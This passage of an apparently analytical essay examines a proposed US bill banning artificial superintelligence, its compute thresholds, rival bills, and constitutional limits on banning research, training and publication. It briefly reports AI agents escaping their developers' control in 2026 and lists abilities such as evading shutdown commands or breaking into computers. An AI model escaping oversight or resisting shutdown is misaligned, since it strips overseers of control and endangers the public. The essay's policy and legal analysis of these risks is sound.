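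The sponsors apparently expect developers to repair some models instead of destroying them, because their summary has the department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This could conflict with the pause, which forbids modifying or fine-tuning models above the threshold. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, so if somebody discovered a new way to get weapons advice from a large model, its developer might not be allowed to train the model to refuse. The bill needs a clear exception for such repairs, much as the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research needed one for surveillance and vaccine work.

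### What a developer can know before training

The compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations can calculate that figure in advance and see that the pause forbids it, but it can only guess whether the finished model will surpass people in most fields or help someone design a weapon. If it guesses wrong, it will already have broken the ban on developing such a model by the time it discovers the ability.

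The word "recklessly" gives some protection against this. In criminal law, a reckless person generally knows about a serious risk and ignores it, so a company that tested its model throughout training and stopped at the first warning would have a good defense. But the same rule could discourage testing, since each test creates a record of what the company knew. The department would counteract this by monitoring advanced models at every stage, including during training. The next section discusses whether the Constitution allows a prison sentence based on such uncertain definitions.

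The threshold of 10^25 operations matches the one in the EU's AI Act, and models like DeepSeek-V3 and R1 fall below it. They would therefore escape the prohibition, whereas the EU law exempts them only from some testing and reporting.

The rule on fine-tuning, by contrast, covers a great deal of minor work. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and fine-tunes it on its own records to summarize them better. This takes very little computation, but the pause as The Standard describes it includes modifying any model above the threshold. The purpose of the broad rule is clear enough, because further training can add dangerous abilities with little computation. A limit on the computation used for fine-tuning, like the one in the draft treaty, would prevent the larger improvements and still allow the hospital's work.

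The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year, almost exactly what DeepSeek-V3 used. If the yearly reduction were sixteenfold, which is within the range Barnett cites, it would take about 6 × 10^23. An annual adjustment could keep up fairly well with the slower rate, but at the faster one the threshold would be badly out of date for much of the year.

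### When would the pause end?

The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the government creates a cabinet department, staffs it fully, and writes rules for a technology that changes every few months. The 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years, and the 2025 suspensions also ran far past their deadline, even though existing agencies with experts on staff were writing the rules.

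A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause by never nominating a secretary, much as health secretaries after 1980 blocked federal money for in vitro fertilization research by not appointing its ethics board. One who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with people who would write weak rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would limit a president's ability to prolong the pause, but it would let companies wait for the deadline if the rules were late.

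### The case for braking

Sen. Bernie Sanders bases his argument largely on the companies' own admissions. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and damage to democracy and the financial system. His office stressed that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and told reporters that no other industry is left to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

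These are good reasons for outside supervision, and probably for stopping some training until it exists. A company that takes two weeks to notice an escape should not be the only judge of whether its next model is safe. The same reasons are weaker support for a permanent ban, because they concern what companies cannot control now. If researchers learned to control much more capable systems, the stated danger would shrink, but the ban would remain until Congress repealed it. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was better on this point because it included conditions for ending the prohibition.

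Sanders also says that the American people, and people throughout the world, must determine the future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Better engineering would not remove this objection. Someone who shares it might oppose even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, because it would obey whoever owned it. Public ownership or strict limits on use might be alternatives to a ban, and choosing between them is a question of who should hold power as much as of safety.

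Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe for humanity. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like a long moratorium than a permanent prohibition. Some AI company employees had already taken a public position in July with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". People inside the companies know the technology well and have some reason to keep quiet, so their warnings deserve attention, but a few endorsements don't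 show how many of their colleagues agree.

Other people alarmed about AI want companies to slow down without stopping. Sanders thinks that is too little, because a driver racing towards a cliff has to "hit the brakes", not just ease off the accelerator. The comparison works if the danger is close and the harm would be irreversible. If researchers could recognize the danger as they approached it, slowing down would let them stop in time and keep the benefits of AI development up to that point. Yudkowsky and Belrose disagreed about this in 2023, and each side can cite the incidents of 2026. Models escaped their developers' control, but the developers found out, stopped some of the work and repaired their systems.

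### Lost benefits and competition with China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders announced the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar in effect answered this kind of objection when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

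A drug company could keep using existing models and train specialized ones below the threshold, so the bill would not end medical research with AI. But the threshold applies regardless of purpose, so a medical model that needed more than 10^25 operations would also have to wait. The harm depends on how long the wait lasts. A one-year pause would delay a treatment by at most about a year, which is serious for the patients who need it, whereas the permanent ban would rule out any treatment that only a superintelligence could discover. Nobody knows how many such treatments there are. ITIF's objection should therefore count more against the permanent ban than against a short pause, unless superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters think.

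President Trump opposes the bill's approach. At the United Nations the day before Sanders introduced it, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him promising, "We will only encourage superintelligence". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models before release. In June he created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

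Trump has also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order would not change what the bill prohibits, since the bill defines its own term. But it could confuse the public debate, because one side would use "superintelligence" to mean a forbidden kind of AI and the other would use it to mean AI in general.

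The stronger version of the argument about China is that an American pause would give China the lead without making the world safer. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but the pause would begin whether or not China agreed. A three-year pause, like the one on gain-of-function research, would last far longer than even the larger of ChinaTalk's two estimates of the American lead. Export controls on AI chips might slow China down in the meantime, but probably not enough for the United States to keep its lead.

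Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is much less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

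Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. A British ban would do little to slow American or Chinese developers, but it could give supporters of a treaty a second government to start with.

### A ban on building data centers

On March 25, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centers. The stated purpose of the bill as introduced is to halt construction until Congress has passed a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

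The conditions for lifting the halt cover much more than safety, so proof that AI was safe would not be enough to end it. According to congress.wiki (2026), Congress would have to create a federal safety review for AI, along with protections for workers, communities and the environment. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) specifies that new data centers must not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, must use union labor, and must receive no taxpayer subsidies. Local residents would be able to reject them. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so in practice they would serve as bargaining terms.

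A ban on construction is easier to enforce than a ban on training because large construction projects are easy to see, and inspectors do not have to work out what the computers inside are doing. The bill would also give the Energy Department the power to inspect data centers and demand records. But the ban is poorly suited to the danger the later bill addresses, because existing data centers could keep training larger models, while a new one that only answered customers' questions would be illegal. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start.

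Companies could also build abroad. To discourage this, the bill would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That might work for a while because few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, but it would require allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate.

People can support restrictions on data centers without having any opinion about superintelligence, which makes the restrictions easier to pass. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local infrastructure. Landes points out that such votes do not show that people want to prohibit advanced AI. They may also be a weak basis for a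 safety policy, because a company could satisfy most of these voters by paying for its own power plant and soundproofing, and then train whatever it liked.

### Reviewing models one at a time

Other proposals would let companies train large models and would judge each model, or each use of it, separately. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of these, S. 2938, in 2025. It would set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department within 90 days. Under the text on congress.wiki, developers would have to supply detailed information about a system's training and design, and could not deploy an advanced system unless they had complied. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, or at least $365 million for a full year. A company worth nearly $1 trillion could easily afford the minimum, so a court would have to set the fine well above it to deter the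 largest developers.

S. 2938 would let a company train a dangerous model as long as the company complied with the bill before deploying it. That is a serious gap if models can do harm before their release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the bill has a practical advantage over the Sanders-Casar definitions, because officials would examine an actual model instead of predicting what one would be like.

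The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on September 3, would require much less. Common Dreams reports that it would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. These would help companies that want to be careful but don't know how, without restraining any that know how but prefer to move faster.

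The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic also keep review of individual models. Anthropic's draft relies on thresholds of harm and a court order. This is narrower than giving a new department power over every advanced model, and it lets a company train in the meantime.

One of Amodei's proposals of November 30 would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before letting any new model, safe or not, help build its successor. Casar told reporters that his bill targets such recursive self-improvement, but it would forbid AI that can improve itself rather than only delay its use for that purpose.

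The wait would have little effect while progress is slow and much more if AI systems began to improve each other rapidly, which is when developers would most need time to test them. If a model needed 60 days to help build the next one, a company could produce about six generations a year without a wait, three with a 60-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait. If building the successor took a year, a 90-day wait would slow the company by only about a fifth. Anthropic's rule for itself is a wait of only 14 days, which would still allow almost five generations a year at 60 days per model.

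A waiting period is also much easier to define than superintelligence. The definition requires the date training ended and some way to tell whether the new model is helping with AI research. An inspector with access to the company's records can easily find the date. Telling whether the model is helping with research is harder, because a model that helps an engineer fix an ordinary bug may be contributing to the next model without anyone calling it research.

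### After the midterm elections

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. That month ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, which suggests bipartisan support for AI legislation, though not necessarily for the superintelligence bill.

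Democrats won both chambers on November 3. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House sponsors, called on the party to put a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Both versions of the bill were still in committee that month. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

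Democratic committee chairs could then hold hearings on a new version and use them to settle which humans an AI must surpass to count as a superintelligence and whether developers may repair a model during the pause. Passing the bill would be much harder. The party has not agreed on a ban, and Khanna's request for inspections and standards may be closer to what most of its members would accept. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto this one if it passed. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

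## Legal limits on forbidding research and model training

If Congress banned superintelligence over a president's veto, AI companies could still ask a court to strike the law down. Their chances would depend largely on what the ban prohibited. American governments can forbid dangerous work fairly easily but can almost never forbid people to publish. Governments have the most freedom when they only refuse to pay for research.

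### Is there a right to do research?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech" and does not mention research. In *Scientist's Right to Research* (1978), the law professor John Robertson argued that it protects research anyway, because freedom to publish means little if the government can stop people from discovering anything to publish. An official who wanted to suppress an idea could forbid the experiment that would test it. Robertson therefore thought scientists had a right to choose their questions, and that the government needed an extremely good reason to rule one out because it feared the answer. He accepted that the government could restrict scientists' methods to protect other people.

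The usual reply is that an experiment is conduct. People can learn something from nearly any act, even arson, but that does not make the act speech. In a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever someone uses it to express a view. Governments may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message if the law serves an important interest and limits expression no more than that interest requires. This test is a form of intermediate scrutiny. A law against conduct that expresses nothing only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

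Robertson and his critics would agree about most safety rules, and both would let the government stop an experiment because a virus might escape. They would disagree about stopping it because someone might learn how to make the virus, since the danger then comes from the knowledge. Supporters of restrictions on gain-of-function research have given both reasons, so a court that accepted Robertson's argument would have to determine which reason was actually behind a ban.

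The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a right to research exists, as *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* points out. Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, argues for limited First Amendment protection. He also notes that California voters added a right to do stem cell research to their state's constitution in 2004. That right binds California's government but cannot override a federal law.

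Outside the United States, several texts protect research explicitly:

| Provision | Wording | When a government may limit the right |
|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | Research "shall be free" | To protect another constitutional value, such as life, health or human dignity, and only in proportion |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 13 | Research shall be "free of constraint" | By law, without destroying the essence of the right, and only as far as a public interest or other people's rights make it necessary (Article 52) |
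| UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, Article 15 | States must respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" | By law, in a way compatible with the right, and solely for the general welfare in a democratic society (Article 4) |

None of these provisions rules out a ban. Germany has the strongest wording and also some of the strictest criminal laws on embryo research. In 2010 its Federal Constitutional Court upheld tight rules on genetically modified crops, partly because scientists had not settled the long-term effects and legislators had a duty to be careful. A government that wanted to restrict AI before anyone could prove the danger would probably cite that decision.

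German and EU judges would ask whether a milder measure would work as well. A class-level ban would have trouble passing this test, because reviewing individual projects is nearly always milder. The government would have to show that reviewers cannot reliably tell dangerous projects from safe ones. The UN covenant matters less in practice. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, while China ratified it in 2001.

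### Publishing and the "born secret" rule

A government order that forbids a publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Two justices would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

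The Atomic Energy Act is the boldest American attempt to keep a whole class of knowledge secret. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or using it to produce energy, unless the government has released the data. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under this law a weapon design is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out from library books. In *Born Classified* (1979), the lawyer James Goodale explained that the government had to show only that the information fitted the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign country, not that anyone had classified or leaked it.

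Goodale was writing about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but that wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

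Warren's comparison is persuasive for hydrogen bombs, but it should require some minimum probability of disaster. Otherwise a judge could use it to suppress anything with the slightest chance of ending the world.

The magazine appealed and asked Warren to lift his order, because the main ideas were already public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren's reply was classified, and the magazine's staff could not get permission to read it. Newspapers then published the secret, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. One district judge had upheld the law as it applied to one article, and no higher court has decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

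The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that similar disputes might arise over other technologies. Its example was recombinant DNA.

### When code counts as speech

AI researchers publish code as well as articles, and the leading cases on code are about encryption. In the 1990s American export rules required a license to post encryption software on the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that source code, the version people can read, is expressive when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew its opinion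 to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not strike down the export rules. It told the lower court to judge them by intermediate scrutiny, because code also makes a computer do things. Neither decision gives anyone a right to run a program regardless of what it does.

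A newer ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is less favorable to programmers. New Jersey had made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. A challenger must show that the law restricts an expressive use of the code. Defense Distributed (2026), the company that publishes the gun files, told the Supreme Court that this ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts, and the Court docketed its petition in August as *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Supreme Court has never ruled on when software counts as speech.

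In *Governing AI R&D*, written before the New Jersey ruling, Mark and Scher (2025) apply *Bernstein* and other cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They doubt that it protects a model's parameters, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. They compare the parameters to object code, the version of a program meant for machines, and wrongly say that *Bernstein* denied it protection. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, and in 2001 another appeals court accepted that programmers can communicate through it. A company that sells access to a secret model would have difficulty calling its parameters a message, but a university that publishes a model for others to study has a better case.

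Scher also helped write the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, so he has an interest in finding that such restrictions are lawful. MIRI, which supervised the legal analysis, says in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the topic is outside its team's expertise and calls the work a starting point.

### Refusing to pay

A constitutional right to do something does not include a right to have the government pay for it. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, reasoning that Congress may fund one activity without funding its alternative. A scientist who loses a grant can still look for private money. Because Congress can choose what to fund, the parties in *Sherley v. Sebelius* argued about what its funding law meant, not whether it could refuse to fund embryo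 research.

The government has less freedom when it uses a grant to control what people do with other money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A university might raise a similar objection if the government cut off its grants because it allowed privately funded gain-of-function research. The 2026 policy mostly avoids this problem because it requires universities to report such research but only encourages them to stop it.

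Private companies pay for most large AI models, so a government that wants to stop the training has to forbid it. The legal difficulties depend on how it writes the ban.

### Capping training compute

A limit of 10^25 operations looks like a rule about conduct, because it restricts how much computation a company may use rather than what the model may say. A company challenging it would probably first argue that training is expression. Barthold (2026) makes much of this argument in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show as protected editorial choices. Barthold thinks AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set goals for a model's behavior and design its guardrails. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

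The company could also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. If a state may not single out the materials of speech for a tax, it might also be barred from rationing the computation needed to train a model that writes.

The government would reply that its cap leaves the company free to make the editorial choices Barthold describes, because it can train a smaller model on any data it likes. Even if a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would have a good chance of winning. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, and preventing a catastrophe is surely at least as important. The government also need not choose the mildest measure that would work, so a company probably could not win just by showing that compute is a crude proxy for danger.

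Exemptions could weaken that defense. If a medical model may exceed the cap but a model that writes about politics may not, the rule depends partly on the model's subject, and courts are much stricter with laws that depend on content. A medical exemption makes sense as policy, but it would be safer to base it on something other than the model's subject.

If courts treated training as speech, they would probably prefer a licensing system to a flat ban. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint. They think a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The department in the Sanders-Casar bill would need these safeguards when it began reviewing models after the pause.

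A company would have little success challenging a compute cap as vague. It can calculate the total compute before training starts, as long as the law specifies whether post-training and distillation count.

A more plausible objection is that the wrong body imposed the cap. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict AI development in general. A president who imposed a cap by executive order would therefore risk having the courts strike it down.

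Even with authority from Congress, an agency could be too slow to keep a threshold current. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the public sees it. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. If both reviews take the full time, the process takes 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of between 1.9 and 3 during that time. Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps, and the annual adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill would hardly work without such an exemption.

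Finally, a company that has spent billions of dollars on training chips could argue that a cap makes them nearly worthless and that the government must compensate it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The government would cite an 1887 case in which Kansas banned making beer after a brewer had legally built his brewery. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing because a state may forbid a use of property that it considers harmful. An AI company would have a weaker case than the brewer, since it could still use its chips to run existing models.

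The government is more likely to have to pay if it physically takes something. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation for requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The MIRI draft would require some owners to move their chips to monitored sites, which is closer to the raisin case than to the brewery case.

Monitoring could also expose trade secrets, which can count as property. xAI has argued that a much milder law, a California statute requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in a preliminary ruling (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*,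 2026). Lawfare reports that xAI appealed, and that Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win on the speech claim. The case may show how courts treat AI companies' secrets, but it concerns disclosure, and no court has ruled on a cap on training.

### Forbidding publication of better methods

A ban on publishing more efficient training methods, like the one in the MIRI draft, would have the least chance of surviving a court challenge. It would forbid communication because of its content, and Mark and Scher consider it a classic prior restraint. The government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be hard, because a paper on efficiency can hurt people only after someone reads it, obtains chips, trains a dangerous model, and then misuses it or loses control of it.

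*The Progressive* would be the government's best precedent. A reader of Morland's article would also have needed many more steps to build a hydrogen bomb, but Judge Warren still blocked publication because the article might save another country time. A method that cuts the computation for a dangerous model to a third would save time too. But hydrogen bombs had already exploded when Warren ruled, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that kind of destruction by AI. The incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, help the government's case somewhat, but they are not comparable to a thermonuclear explosion.

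Warren's order also covered parts of one article, which he had read. A ban on publishing a whole class of methods would apply to papers that no judge had seen and that might be harmless. The government would be more likely to win an order against a single paper with detailed instructions for making something very dangerous.

The definition could also be challenged as vague. Warren ruled that the Atomic Energy Act was not vague as applied to Morland's article, but an atomic weapon is much easier to recognize than a method that will make general-purpose AI more efficient. The inventors of the transformer, for example, could have argued that they were working on translation and had no way of knowing that the ban applied to them.

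Signing a treaty would not solve the problem, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. The United States would therefore have to attach a reservation to the treaty or find other ways to keep the methods secret.

There are other ways to keep methods secret. The government can hold its own employees and contractors to secrecy agreements, and AI companies already keep many of their best methods from competitors. A ban on publication would therefore matter most for universities, where the argument for academic freedom is strongest. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order people who apply for patents to keep their inventions secret, and lets them claim compensation. Copying that rule would answer most complaints about property, but it would not help a researcher who wants to publish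 and does not care about the money.

Even a valid ban would be awkward to enforce. Mark and Scher explain that the government seldom prosecutes leaks of nuclear secrets, partly because a public trial could reveal more of them. A ban on a training method could raise the same problem, because proving that the method was dangerous might require explaining in court why it works.

### Making superintelligence a crime

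The most serious objection to a criminal ban on superintelligence is vagueness. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law is void if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. Federal appeals courts struck down Louisiana's ban on fetal experiments on this ground in 1986, and Arizona's in 2000, because doctors could not tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted test or treatment.

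The government would cite the Third Circuit's more recent decision on 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed argued that nobody could know which files "may be used" to print a gun, since one programmer can use a file that is worthless to another. The court answered that a law is vague only if it leaves uncertain what the jury must find. A jury can determine whether a file can make a printer produce a gun, and it must acquit if the evidence is unclear.

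The Sanders-Casar definition has that defect, because it does not specify which humans a model must surpass or how to divide up the fields. A jury that knew all of a model's test scores might still be unable to decide whether the model met the definition. The recklessness requirement would protect a company that had no warning of what its model could do, but would not supply the missing standard. Congress could fix the definition by naming the tests and the people to compare models with, or by having the new department do so before anyone could be prosecuted.

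Some of the bill's "precursor characteristics" are much clearer than "uplift" in weapons design, which has no natural meaning. A jury can decide whether a model evaded a shutdown command or broke into a computer without permission, although the law would still have to specify how often a model must do this before it counts as having the forbidden ability.

A company's own statements could also weaken its claim that a ban is too vague. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague when applied to others. A developer that told investors its next model would outperform every human expert in every field would have trouble arguing that it did not know the ban applied.

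The company would also argue that the law restricts speech, because it forbids a system for the ideas it can produce. The government would reply that it is concerned with what the system can do, and *Holder* would support the government here too. In that case the Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as using international law, without proof that an attack was close. Mark and Scher infer that judges may accept future AI dangers as a reason for restrictions. They expect judges to find the danger of AI helping with biological weapons more convincing than loss of control, because loss of control is more abstract. That would be a problem for the bill's sponsors, who worry mainly about loss of control.

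A claim that the ban took property would depend on whether the banned system already existed. Nobody owns a superintelligence yet, so a ban only on future systems would take nothing that exists, apart from some of the value of the chips and research meant to produce one. But the bill would forbid owning a superintelligence as well as building one. Under the sponsors' September 3 wording, which covered AI that merely matched human abilities, OpenAI might have had to give up GPT-6 Astra soon after it went on sale. The brewery case suggests that OpenAI would have lost a claim for compensation even then, unless the government had kept the model for its own use.
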